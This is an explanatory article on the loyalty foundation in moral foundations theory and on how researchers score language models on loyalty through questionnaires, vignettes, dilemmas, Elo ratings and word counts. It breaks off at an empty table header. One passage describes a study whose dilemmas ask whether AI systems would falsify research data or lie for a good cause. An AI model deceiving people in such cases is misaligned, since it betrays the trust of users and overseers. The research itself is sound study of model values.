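# The loyalty foundation in moral psychology and its measurement in language models

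## Loyalty in moral foundations theory and how it is measured in people

Moral foundations theory comes from social psychology. Its proponents hold that people judge right and wrong mostly by quick intuition, and that these intuitions come in several distinct kinds, one of which concerns loyalty to one's own group. Psychologists have built questionnaires, one-sentence stories and word lists to measure how much weight a person gives to each kind, and researchers now use the same materials with language models. A model's loyalty score is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests require of people and how people answer them.

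### Origins of the theory

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Craig Joseph, a cultural psychologist, wanted to explain why moralities differ enormously between societies yet share some elements nearly everywhere, such as reciprocity, loyalty, some respect for authority, limits on violence, and rules about food and sex. In *Intuitive ethics* (2004), they proposed that evolution has prepared the human mind to react with a flash of approval or disapproval to certain patterns in social life, and that each culture builds its own virtues on these reactions. Haidt calls the essay his first statement of moral foundations theory.

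They drew a comparison with fear. People easily learn to fear snakes and hardly ever learn to fear flowers, and cultures differ in how much they encourage the fear of snakes. "Innate" in this theory therefore means a readiness to learn. Differences between cultures do not count against the claim, which makes it hard to test with survey scores alone.

Haidt and Joseph described each kind of intuition as a module, a mental mechanism that responds automatically to a certain kind of event. A module has a proper domain, the events it evolved to handle, and an actual domain, everything that triggers it today. The suffering module evolved to alarm a mother when her own child is in distress, but it also makes people pity a baby seal on television, which is only in its actual domain.

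To choose the modules, they took five scholarly works on human universals, cultural differences and primate behaviour, listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees clearly evaluate as good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity as a fourth module based on research on disgust.

Loyalty had no module of its own. It appeared in their table as a virtue under hierarchy, next to obedience and deference. In the text they divided it: loyalty to friends and peers grows out of reciprocity, while loyalty to chiefs and generals grows out of hierarchy. Only a footnote suggested a separate "ingroup" module, as the best candidate for a fifth. (Later accounts tidy this up. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, credit the 2004 essay with five foundations.)

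The promotion came soon after. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, treated ingroup loyalty as a foundation in its own right, and Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, tested the five-part scheme in four studies. The current list, with the one later addition, is:

- Care: avoiding physical and emotional harm to others. Early papers call it "harm".
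- Fairness: treating people justly, respecting their rights and not cheating them.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group and condemning betrayal. Early papers call it "ingroup".
- Authority: deferring to legitimate authorities and keeping up traditions.
- Sanctity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. The questionnaires call it "purity".
- Liberty: resisting oppression and interference. The standard questionnaires leave it out, and researchers who want it add items, nine of them in *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing*.

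The theory's proponents do not insist on this number of foundations. In 2013 they set out five criteria for a foundation, which Atari and colleagues restate: people apply it when judging third parties, it comes with automatic emotional evaluations, it is widespread across cultures, there is evidence of innate preparedness for it, and it fits an existing evolutionary model.

### What the loyalty foundation covers

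Published definitions of the loyalty foundation agree that it concerns a person's group but differ on whether it includes competing with outsiders. Atari and colleagues define it as intuitions about cooperating with ingroups and competing with outgroups. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of the Dutch translations of two instruments, defines it as the tendency to fulfil the obligations of group membership, including self-sacrifice. Someone who would do a great deal for a friend but has no interest in competing with anyone fits the Dutch study's definition but only the cooperative half of Atari and colleagues' definition.

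In moral foundations theory, the loyalty foundation evolved to help keep coalitions together. Groups in human prehistory competed with each other, the argument goes, and those whose members stuck together had an advantage over those whose members defected. Haidt and Joseph placed the proper domain of their ingroup module (what it evolved to respond to) at the boundaries of a kin group living together. Its actual domain (what triggers it now) includes ethnic groups, sports teams and gatherings of hobbyists. They thought such a module likely because people feel trust and loyalty towards strangers in the same group. This reasoning infers past selection from present behaviour, but we would expect much the same behaviour if people instead learned group loyalty in childhood because every society needs it.

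Atari and colleagues deliberately wrote many questionnaire items about emotional reactions, so the questionnaires are a good guide to the emotions associated with loyalty. Their loyalty items mention feeling proud when a member of one's community wins an international competition and being upset when people have no loyalty to their country. The virtues are loyalty itself, patriotism and readiness to make sacrifices for the group. The vice is betrayal, and proponents often call the foundation loyalty/betrayal.

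Loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) are the binding foundations, which concern the cohesion of the group and the individual's place in it. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which concern the protection of individuals. This division rests partly on theory and partly on how people's scores correlate. Atari and colleagues analyzed answers from 262,629 Americans on the research website YourMorals and found that care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another, with almost no connection between the two. Foundations within the binding cluster are closely related. In a mostly American sample, loyalty scores on their new questionnaire correlated almost as strongly with authority scores on the old one (.67) as with loyalty scores on the old one (.70), where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

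This division mostly disappears outside the United States. When Atari and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis in 19 other nations, 16 of them showed a single cluster containing every foundation. Ireland and New Zealand came close to the American pattern. Peru also had two clusters, but one contained equality and purity and the other contained the remaining foundations.

Many researchers report only a "binding" score, the average of loyalty, authority and purity, as *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* does. This score is a reasonable summary for Americans but may not be for other populations, and in any population it hides cases where loyalty and purity move in opposite directions.

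### The 30-item questionnaire

Most published loyalty scores come from the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented the evidence for its validity. The questionnaire has two parts, with six items in total for each of the five original foundations. In Part 1, respondents rate how relevant each consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In Part 2, they rate their agreement with moral statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each part has three loyalty items.

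| Item | Format | Content | Object of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Relevance | Whether an action showed love for one's country | Country |
| 9 | Relevance | Whether someone did something to betray his or her group | Any group |
| 14 | Relevance | Whether someone showed a lack of loyalty | Unspecified |
| 19 | Agreement | Pride in the history of one's country | Country |
| 25 | Agreement | Loyalty to family members even when they have done wrong | Family |
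| 30 | Agreement | Being a team player matters more than expressing oneself | Team |

The item numbers on the printed form go past 30 because the form includes two extra questions to catch people who are not paying attention. One asks whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong.

People answer relevance items by reporting how their own moral thinking works, and agreement items by giving a moral opinion. Item 25, an agreement item, is the only one of the six in which loyalty clearly conflicts with another value.

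To score the form, one adds up the six answers for each foundation, which gives a number from 0 to 30. The form prints the averages of politically moderate Americans:

| Foundation | Average of US moderates (0–30) |
|---|---|
| Care | 20.2 |
| Fairness | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | 16.0 |
| Authority | 16.5 |
| Sanctity | 12.6 |

A total of 16.0 is about 2.7 per item, just above the midpoint of 2.5. On the Part 2 scale, the average moderate falls between slightly disagreeing and slightly agreeing with the loyalty statements, closer to agreeing. Moderates average about 3.4 per item on care.

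Researchers report loyalty scores on different scales. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* divides the total by six, for a score from 0 to 5, while *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* codes the answers from 1 to 6 and then averages them. The same moderate therefore scores 16.0 as a total, 2.7 on the first paper's scale and 3.7 on the second's, so comparing two papers requires checking which scale each one used. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* also reports an internal consistency of .71 for the loyalty items, which measures how closely the six answers rise and fall together. Psychologists usually want at least .70.

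### The 2023 revision

Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire as the MFQ-2, using samples from 25 populations. Their largest theoretical change was splitting fairness into equality (equal shares for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to contribution). The MFQ-2 has 36 items, six for each of its six foundations. They also dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the scales' internal consistency and confused some researchers, who used only half the test. Every item is now a statement, and respondents rate how well it describes them from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). A foundation's score is the average of its six ratings.

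Three of the loyalty items are about country. One reads, "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country," and the other two are about teaching children to be loyal to their country and defending it if called upon. Two items are about community, and one is about the loyalty of a sports team's members to each other. The old questionnaire had an item about family, but the new one does not.

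Atari and colleagues first tried 19 loyalty items, which they list in their supplement. Four concerned family and two concerned friends. One of the family items attributed the strength of a family to its members' loyalty to each other, and the final questionnaire has nearly the same sentence about a sports team. The old team-player item did no better than the family items. The researchers dropped it, tried a reworded version in the next round and left that out too.

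All six items count equally in the loyalty score, but the common factor behind them mainly reflects attachment to one's country. An item's loading measures how closely the answers to it follow that factor. The three country items have loadings between .70 and .83, the two community items have .37 and .27, and the sports team item has .10.

The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, is still an improvement by the usual standards. Its loyalty scale had an average reliability of .89 across 19 nations, and at least .83 in each. The MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variation in related measures such as empathy and religiosity, compared with 30% for the original. Researchers dispute whether either version measures loyalty as the theory defines it, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that no earlier statistical model of the original questionnaire fitted the data well.

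### Vignettes and word lists

Respondents to the moral foundations vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, judge particular acts rather than describe themselves as they would in a questionnaire. Each vignette is one sentence describing a person's act that is meant to breach only one foundation. In one loyalty vignette, a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. Respondents rate how wrong the act is on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong".

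The loyalty score is the average rating of the loyalty vignettes, and people's ratings also provide a human baseline for language models. The score measures only how strongly someone condemns disloyalty, not how much they admire a person who makes sacrifices to stay loyal.

The Moral Foundations Dictionary is a list of words for each foundation. The loyalty list includes forms of "loyal", "patriot", "betray" and "traitor". A program counts how many words in a text appear on each list and divides by the length of the text. The method needs no respondents and is easy to apply to any speech, post or book. However, it measures how much people talk about loyalty, not whether they value it, so a sermon praising patriotism can get the same score as one condemning it.

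Graham, Haidt and Nosek used the Moral Foundations Dictionary to compare sermons by liberal and conservative clergy. Liberal clergy used more ingroup words, the opposite of what questionnaire results would suggest, while conservative clergy used more authority and purity words. When other researchers later repeated the analysis on a much larger collection of texts, only about 30% of the original results held up, and the differences were roughly 38 times smaller.

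### Loyalty and political ideology

The theory's best-known finding, about American politics, is that liberals endorse care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorse all five more evenly. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found this pattern in all four of their studies. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) again found, among 2,212 US participants, that conservatives endorsed ingroup loyalty more than liberals did.

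According to the scoring notes on the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, liberals score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt and Graham concluded from this kind of pattern that conservatives have moral concerns, including loyalty to the group, that liberals do not recognize as moral at all.

Outside the United States, the link between loyalty and right-wing politics exists but is weaker than that suggests. Atari and colleagues asked 3,902 people in 19 nations to place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, and predicted their answers from all six MFQ-2 scores. The coefficient for loyalty was 0.24, so a person who scored one point higher on loyalty and the same on everything else would be predicted to stand about a quarter of a point further right. Authority (0.55) and, in the other direction, equality (−0.57)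 were considerably stronger predictors. The relation with loyalty was linear, with no sign that it rises or falls sharply at the political extremes.

This evidence doesn't show whether moral intuitions shape politics or politics shapes moral intuitions. The theory's proponents have tended to assume the former. Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2019 that people's ideology predicted their later foundation scores, while the scores did not predict later ideology. If they are right, a loyalty score partly reflects the political side someone has already taken.

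### Loyalty across cultures

The first international comparison came from the 2011 paper behind the original questionnaire. As Atari and colleagues recount, it compared participants from South, East and Southeast Asia with participants from Western countries, and found slightly stronger concern for loyalty and purity among the Asian participants. Everyone in the study had found the same American website and answered in English, so the sample is weak evidence about Asia at large.

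Atari and colleagues' own samples are better. They recruited about 205 people in each of 19 nations, matched them to the national population on characteristics such as age and gender, and used local languages. Average loyalty scores ranged from 2.66 in Japan to 4.42 in Egypt on the 1-to-5 scale. A selection follows, with scores for the care foundation for comparison. Each rank is a foundation's place among that nation's six averages.

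| Nation | Loyalty | Care | Rank of loyalty among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.42 | 4.38 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.20 | 4.24 | 2 |
| Nigeria | 4.11 | 4.32 | 4 |
| Russia | 3.87 | 3.96 | 3 |
| France | 3.86 | 4.08 | 4 |
| Switzerland | 3.58 | 3.95 | 3 |
| Ireland | 3.29 | 4.01 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | 3.84 | 4 |
| Japan | 2.66 | 3.03 | 4 |

Loyalty scores rose with a nation's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of .25. The correlation was stronger for purity (.43) and weaker for care (.16). Loyalty differed more by religion, with Muslims averaging 4.16, Christians 3.85 and people without a religion 3.19. More than four fifths of the Muslim respondents came from Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so these averages alone cannot separate the effect of religion from that of living in those countries. Men scored only slightly higher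 on loyalty than women.

These comparisons assume that the items work the same way in each language and country. Atari and colleagues tested this, counting a scale as passing if no more than 25% of its item parameters differed between nations. Loyalty passed narrowly at 24.6%, while purity failed at 39.5%.

Japan shows why it helps to separate loyalty's level, or how strongly people endorse it, from its rank among the other values. Japan's level is by far the lowest of the 19 countries. But Japanese respondents also gave the lowest averages for care, equality, proportionality and authority, which may reflect reluctance to use the top of the scale as much as moral indifference. Loyalty ranks fourth of the six values in Japan, as it does in France and Nigeria.

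Loyalty ranked first in two of the 19 nations, second in one, third in six and fourth in ten. It never ranked lower because equality and purity scored below it in every nation. Care scored higher than loyalty in 15. Some of this ordering surely comes from the wording of the items, since it is easier to agree that everyone should love their own community than that everyone should have the same income or that virginity until marriage is admirable. Different statements about loyalty could raise or lower its rank.

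## How loyalty is turned into a score for a language model

Researchers score a language model on loyalty by giving it written questions and converting its answers into a number. They use seven main formats, and the same model can score high in one and low in another. This section illustrates the formats with an invented case in which an employee learns that a close colleague has falsified a safety record. A loyal employee would protect the colleague, or at least talk to him before telling anyone else. All the results given for this case are also invented.

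### Questionnaire items

In the oldest format, the model fills in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as a person would. Researchers put each item into a prompt with the permitted answers, then average the model's ratings on the six loyalty items. A model that answers 2, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 3 gets a loyalty score of 17 divided by 6, or 2.8, just above the average of 2.7 for politically moderate Americans. The score is a weak guide to what the model would tell the employee, because the closest item is about standing by family members who have done wrong.

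In an early study of this kind, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM, Google's 62-billion-parameter model, and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3). Each prompt contained instructions, the six possible labels and a sample answer, such as "The sky is blue" with the label "very relevant". They varied the sample's label so that it would not bias the answers. They asked each question 50 times, each time in a fresh prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and kept the most common answer.

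Some answers varied a lot across these repeats. DaVinci3's answers about love of country had a standard deviation of 1.44 on the 0-to-5 scale, while its answers about betraying one's group did not vary. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so the variation probably came from the meaningless label in the sample answer.

When Abdulhai and colleagues put 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire, DaVinci2's overall loyalty and fairness scores hardly moved, while its care and authority scores moved more. They also tried five sentences meant to raise the loyalty score, and "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" raised it most.

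Abdulhai and colleagues then put the same sentence before a simulated conversation with a charity worker. DaVinci2 donated $145 on average, compared with $93 when the prompt had no such sentence and $88 after "You do not like to cause harm." They take this as a sign that questionnaire scores go together with behaviour on other tasks. The evidence is thin, partly because the sentence mentions sacrifice, and giving money away is a sacrifice whether or not the giver is loyal to anybody. Telling the model that it was politically conservative also cut the average donation to $24, although conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty.

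Without any added sentence, most of these models scored closest to political conservatives. Later work with newer models and a different test found the opposite lean, with loyalty scores below the human average. Because both the models and the test changed, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

### Wrongness ratings

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 of the moral foundations vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The model rates the act on the vignettes' usual five-point scale, numbered here from 0 to 4.

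A model may give a different rating each time, so one answer is not enough. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten separate queries. The xAI models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models also reveal how probable each answer was, and for these Kirgis weighted the three most probable ratings:

```
score = s1 × p1 + s2 × p2 + s3 × p3
```

The score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model rates the invented vignette "You see an employee reporting a close colleague for falsifying a safety record," giving a 0 with probability 0.60, a 1 with probability 0.30 and a 2 with probability 0.08. Its score is 0 + 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. Averaging the ratings from ten queries estimates much the same quantity less precisely, since a rating with a probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten queries.

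To compare models with people, Kirgis subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the model's rating, then averaged the differences across the vignettes for each foundation. If people gave the report an average of 1.5, the model would score about one point below them and look disloyal. But the model may have given a low rating either because it attaches little weight to loyalty or because it attaches a lot of weight to safety.

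### Accepting or choosing a loyal action

Researchers can also ask what the model would do. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues built a set of 1,079 dilemmas for *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025). Each dilemma has six possible actions, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. In one, a manager at a software company discovers a security flaw in a major product. The caring action is to warn all affected users immediately, and the loyal action is to work on the flaw with the team first. The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 generations.

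In the simplest version, the model is shown one action and asked whether it would take it. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the model accepts the action. Suppose the loyal action in the invented case is to talk to the colleague privately before telling anyone else. If the model accepts it in 70 of 100 versions of the story, it scores 70%, which looks fairly loyal. However, the score also depends on how readily a model agrees to any action. GPT-3.5 accepted the caring action in 97% of dilemmas, while Claude 3 accepted it in only 65%.

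A forced choice removes this problem, because the model has to reject at least one action. Jotautaitė and colleagues offered two, three or all six actions at a time, which gives 15 pairs, 20 triples and one full set per dilemma. The score is how often the model picks the loyal action when it is one of the options. A model choosing at random would pick it 50% of the time from two, 33% from three and 17% from six.

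How often a model picks an action can depend on the number of options, even if its preferences never change. Suppose our invented model always ranks warning the people in danger first, the private talk second and the other four actions below that. It then picks the private talk from four of the five pairs that include it (80%) and six of the ten triples that include it (60%), but never from the full set (0%).

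Jotautaitė and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted the loyal action in 62% of dilemmas but chose it in only 5% when picking from six options. A gap like this doesn't show that a model is inconsistent. It would be better evidence of inconsistency if the model ranked loyalty above another value in one format and below it in another.

### Dilemmas tagged with values

The next format starts from dilemmas with two options and adds labels for the values behind each. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, had GPT-4 write 1,360 everyday dilemmas and list the values that support each option. They ended up with 301 values and sorted them into broader schemes, including the moral foundations. When a model picks an option, it "selects" the values on that side and "neglects" those on the other. For each foundation, the score is:

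```
score = (times selected − times neglected) / total occurrences
```

Dividing by the total is necessary because some foundations come up far more often than others. The six models tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, favoured care over loyalty.

In this format, the employee must either report the colleague or stay silent. Suppose silence is labeled as the loyal choice, and the model chooses it in 40 of 100 versions and chooses reporting in the other 60. The loyalty score is then (40 − 60) / 100, or −20%.

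The score depends on the labels as well as the choices. Reporting could also be loyal, to the company or to the other workers. If the labelling model had assigned loyalty to reporting in 20 of the 60 versions where the tested model reported, the same answers would have scored (60 − 40) / 100, or +20%.

When an option is labelled with several values, a model that chooses it gets credit for all of them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from the same set in which someone named Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The paper lists six values on the side of disclosure, including honesty, courage and love, so choosing disclosure counts towards all six. A newer labelling prompt, in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), allows only the most dominant value for each option. This avoids undeserved credit, but it leaves loyalty uncounted in every dilemma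 where loyalty is the second strongest motive.

### Elo ratings

Researchers can treat the same kind of choice as a match between values and rate the values with Elo, the system chess federations use to rank players. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 20 models in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, using 3,000 dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems. If a model reports research data honestly when falsifying them would bring in money to protect sick children, truthfulness wins a match against protection. Their list of 16 values does not include loyalty, but the method works for any value.

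Every value starts with the same rating, usually 1,000. Before a match between loyalty and a rival, the formula gives loyalty an expected score E, which is its predicted chance of winning:

```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − loyalty's rating) / 400))
```

After the match, loyalty's rating changes:

```
new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)
```

S is 1 if loyalty won and 0 if it lost. K, commonly 32, is the most a score can change in one match. If loyalty and care both start at 1,000, E is 0.5, and a loss to care lowers loyalty to 1,000 + 32 × (0 − 0.5) = 984 and raises care to 1,016. Surprising results change the scores more. If loyalty stood at 900 and beat a value rated 1,100, it would gain about 24 points, compared with 16 for beating a value with the same rating.

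The invented model stayed silent in 40 of 100 versions, so loyalty has 40 wins and 60 losses. Against rivals that stay near 1,000, loyalty's rating would settle at around 930, the rating at which the formula predicts a 40% chance of winning. It would drift a little depending on the order of the matches, because each update starts from the previous rating.

The method can also rank acts instead of values. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models which of two people is morally better, then averaged the ratings of the acts within each foundation.

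### Loyalty words in the model's reasons

Researchers can also score the model's explanation instead of its choice. The simplest way is to count how many of its words the Moral Foundations Dictionary lists under each foundation. Suppose the model advises reporting the colleague and explains why in 200 words, writing that loyalty matters, that the employee may feel like a traitor and that nobody wants to betray a friend. If the explanation contains six loyalty words and two care words, it scores 3% on loyalty and 1% on care, even though the model recommended the disloyal act.

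Kirgis used a more flexible method called FrameAxis, which represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. It draws a line between a foundation's virtue words and its vice words, such as loyalty and betrayal. Each word in the explanation adds to the foundation's "intensity" according to how closely it aligns with that line. This method also counts words that are missing from the dictionary, but it doesn't show which side the model takes either.

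*MFTCXplain* (2025) describes earlier research that gives another reason to be careful with loyalty in particular. People with stronger concerns about care, fairness or purity used more words related to those concerns, but the research found no such relation for loyalty or authority.

### One model, seven results

The invented results for the same model look like this:

| Format | Result for loyalty | Impression |
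|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2.8 out of 5, US moderates 2.7 | Average |
| Wrongness rating of the report | 0.46 out of 4, people 1.5 | Disloyal |
| Accepting one loyal action | 70% | Loyal |
| Choosing from two, three or six | 80%, 60%, 0% | Loyal, then disloyal |
| Tagged dilemmas | −20%, or +20% with other labels | Either |
| Elo rating | About 930, average 1,000 | Somewhat disloyal |
| Loyalty words | 3% of words, care 1% | Loyal |

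These results do not contradict each other, because "loyal" means something different in almost every row. It means a private talk in one, silence in another, and the use of certain words in a third. A claim that a model ranks loyalty low therefore needs to state the test format used.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Many researchers divide the formats by whether they measure stated or revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model reports when asked directly about its values, for example in a questionnaire. Researchers infer a revealed preference from the model's choices in concrete situations. Vignette ratings fall between the two. In most of this research, "revealed" means only that the model chose an option in a written story, because nobody observes it acting.

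The way a model ranks values when asked can differ sharply from the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. Chiu, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value mattered more in every pair of their 16 values, then compared the resulting ranking with the one from the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, although it came first in their dilemma choices.

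Part of this gap comes from forcing models to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Allowing these neutral answers only in the direct questions, and excluding them from the ranking, made the two orders agree much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, many models hardly ever picked a side, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. So a forced choice can produce a ranking from a model that would otherwise not give one. Neither study included loyalty, but forced-choice results on loyalty are open to the same doubt.

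Jotautaitė and colleagues give three reasons for replacing human surveys with purpose-built dilemmas. Surveys capture only stated preferences. They are also too short, given that a model can answer thousands of questions. Finally, models' training data may include the surveys and their published results. Abdulhai and colleagues had already suggested that GPT-3 may have looked conservative because its training data included questionnaires that conservatives had filled in.

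New dilemmas solve the problem of length, but they may solve the problem of training data only temporarily, since later models may train on any published set. They also make the test depend on another model, because GPT-4o both wrote and graded the dilemmas of Jotautaitė and colleagues. By their count, 1,068 dilemmas in the final set represent care well, but only 821 represent loyalty well. Models may reject some loyal actions because GPT-4o wrote weak versions of them.

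### Stability, rank and level

A model has a stable preference for or against loyalty if its choice survives five changes that should make no moral difference:

- Repetition: researchers ask exactly the same question again.
- Rewording: they describe the falsified record in other words.
- Reordering: they change the presentation order, so that reporting the colleague comes first instead of second.
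- A change of format: they ask for a rating instead of a choice, while keeping the loyal and disloyal acts the same.
- A morally irrelevant change of situation: the colleague has a different name, or the record concerns a crane instead of a lift.

If a model reports the colleague only when the false record has already injured someone, it is responding to a relevant change in the situation, so the different answer does not make it unstable. The same is true if its answers change after it is told that it would die for its country. Abdulhai and colleagues properly tested stability by using random book passages, and DaVinci2's loyalty score stayed largely stable.

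A model's average score can hide unstable answers. If researchers shuffle the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one will choose loyalty half the time, just like a model with no preference between loyalty and the competing value. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask each question in both orders and compare the answers. A full ranking of values also requires transitivity, meaning that if the model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C.

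As with the Japanese survey scores, it helps to distinguish loyalty's rank from its level, which for a model can be its average rating or how often the model accepts the loyal action. Rating and accept-or-reject questions measure both. Elo ratings measure only rank, because each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays at 1,000 however strongly the model endorses the values overall. In the accept-or-reject test by Jotautaitė and colleagues, loyalty ranked last of the six foundations for both GPT-4 and Claude 3, but GPT-4 accepted the loyal action in 62% of dilemmas and Claude 3 in 16%.

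## The view that models consistently rank loyalty low

On this view, language models from different companies rank values in much the same order, with loyalty at or near the bottom. The claim is about loyalty's rank relative to other values, not its absolute level. The supporting studies cover more than 20 models and use different dilemmas and different rival values, but nearly all the models date from 2023 to 2025.

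### Truth against loyalty

The most one-sided result comes from *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), which tested 20 models from six families on 1,730 dilemmas and reported that models chose truth over loyalty in 93.48% of cases. The newest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the others included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The categories come from Rushworth Kidder's book *How Good People Make Tough Choices* (1996). Kidder separates moral temptations, where one option is plainly wrong, from dilemmas, where a real value supports each option. He sorts dilemmas into four conflicts: truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, and justice against mercy. Loyalty here means commitment to an individual, an organization or a set of ideologies, which is broader than the loyalty foundation, which concerns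 a person's group.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, covering 23 domains such as healthcare, friendship and the military. Each model wrote ten dilemmas per domain for each conflict, so at most 460 set truth against loyalty. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. The truthful action is to confront him and urge him to confess, and the loyal action is to keep the secret.

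| Conflict | Side that models preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Truth or loyalty | Truth | 93.48% |
| Long term or short term | Long term | 83.69% |
| Community or individual | Community | 72.37% |
| Justice or mercy | Mercy | 68.49% |

(The paper's closing summary attributes the last figure to justice instead, which contradicts its own results section.)

The third row fits less well with the view that models rank loyalty low, because loyalty is a binding foundation and the models took the community's side almost three times out of four. In one of these dilemmas, a conservationist finds that a logging company is illegally clearing a protected area, but the local community depends on the company for jobs. The option on the community's side is to keep the logging secret, and its listed benefit is "maintaining loyalty to the local community". The 93% figure is good evidence that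 these models rarely recommend hiding the truth for somebody's sake, but weaker evidence that they give little weight to groups.

### Which answers count towards the 93%

Yuan and colleagues asked each model about every dilemma in four ways. They asked which of two actions it would recommend, then repeated the question with the actions in reverse order. They also asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether it would recommend Action A over Action B, and repeated that with the order reversed. They counted only the dilemmas for which a model recommended the same action all four times.

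This rule removes answers that depend on presentation order. It also removes every dilemma in which a model has no settled answer, and there were many of these:

| Model | Same action in both orders of the first question | Same action under all four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 68.7% |

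Reversing the order made little difference to these models. Turning the question into a yes-or-no question made more.

Yuan and colleagues also left out the nine models that gave consistent answers less often than Llama 3 8B, whose rate was 47.4%. Seven were smaller versions of Llama 2, Qwen2 and Yi-1.5. The other two were Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had written more than half of the dilemmas.

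The 93% therefore covers only the dilemmas on which one of the 11 remaining models has a settled answer, which is nearly always truth. If each model's overall agreement rate and the average preference for truth both apply to dilemmas between truth and loyalty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reliably choose truth in roughly 77% of them and loyalty in roughly 5%, with no settled answer in the remaining 17%. Llama 3 8B would reliably choose truth in about 44% and loyalty in about 3%, and would have no settled answer in more than half.

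Even if every unsettled dilemma were counted for loyalty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still favour truth by a comfortable margin, but Llama 3 8B might not. The finding therefore seems solid for the most consistent models in the study, but it describes only part of the weaker models' behaviour.

### Adding consequences

A model's preference for truth might depend on the outcome it predicts. To test this, Yuan and colleagues attached a good or bad consequence to each action. For example, if the woman confronts the cheating brother, the good consequence is that he confesses and the couple repair their marriage, and the bad one is that his wife feels betrayed and becomes distant from the woman. They tried four combinations of good and bad consequences and measured how much the models' choices varied between them. Of the four conflicts, most models' choices varied least on truth against loyalty and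 most on justice against mercy.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a harsher version, in which the action a model had chosen led to a bad result and the other action to a good one. Across all four conflicts combined, GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9 to 10% and Qwen2 7B in 31.9%. They conclude that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that some actions are right or wrong regardless of their results.

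That conclusion seems too strong. The consequences are short and often mild. For example, keeping the brother's secret leads to guilt that strains the woman's relationship with him. A consequentialist could easily think this harm is too small to outweigh the reasons already in the story. A 93 to 7 preference would also have to weaken a great deal before many choices changed. The test is still evidence for the low-ranking view, because a modest change in the expected outcome does not lead models to favour loyalty.

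### Loyalty against the other foundations

Truth is not a moral foundation, so a model could prefer truth to loyalty and still rank loyalty above authority or sanctity. Jotautaitė and colleagues tested this with dilemmas that each offered six actions. When the actions appeared one at a time, all nine models accepted the loyal one least often. When the models had to choose among all six, loyalty came last for eight of the nine.

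| Model | Loyalty accepted alone | Next lowest foundation, accepted alone | Loyalty chosen from six (chance 17%) |
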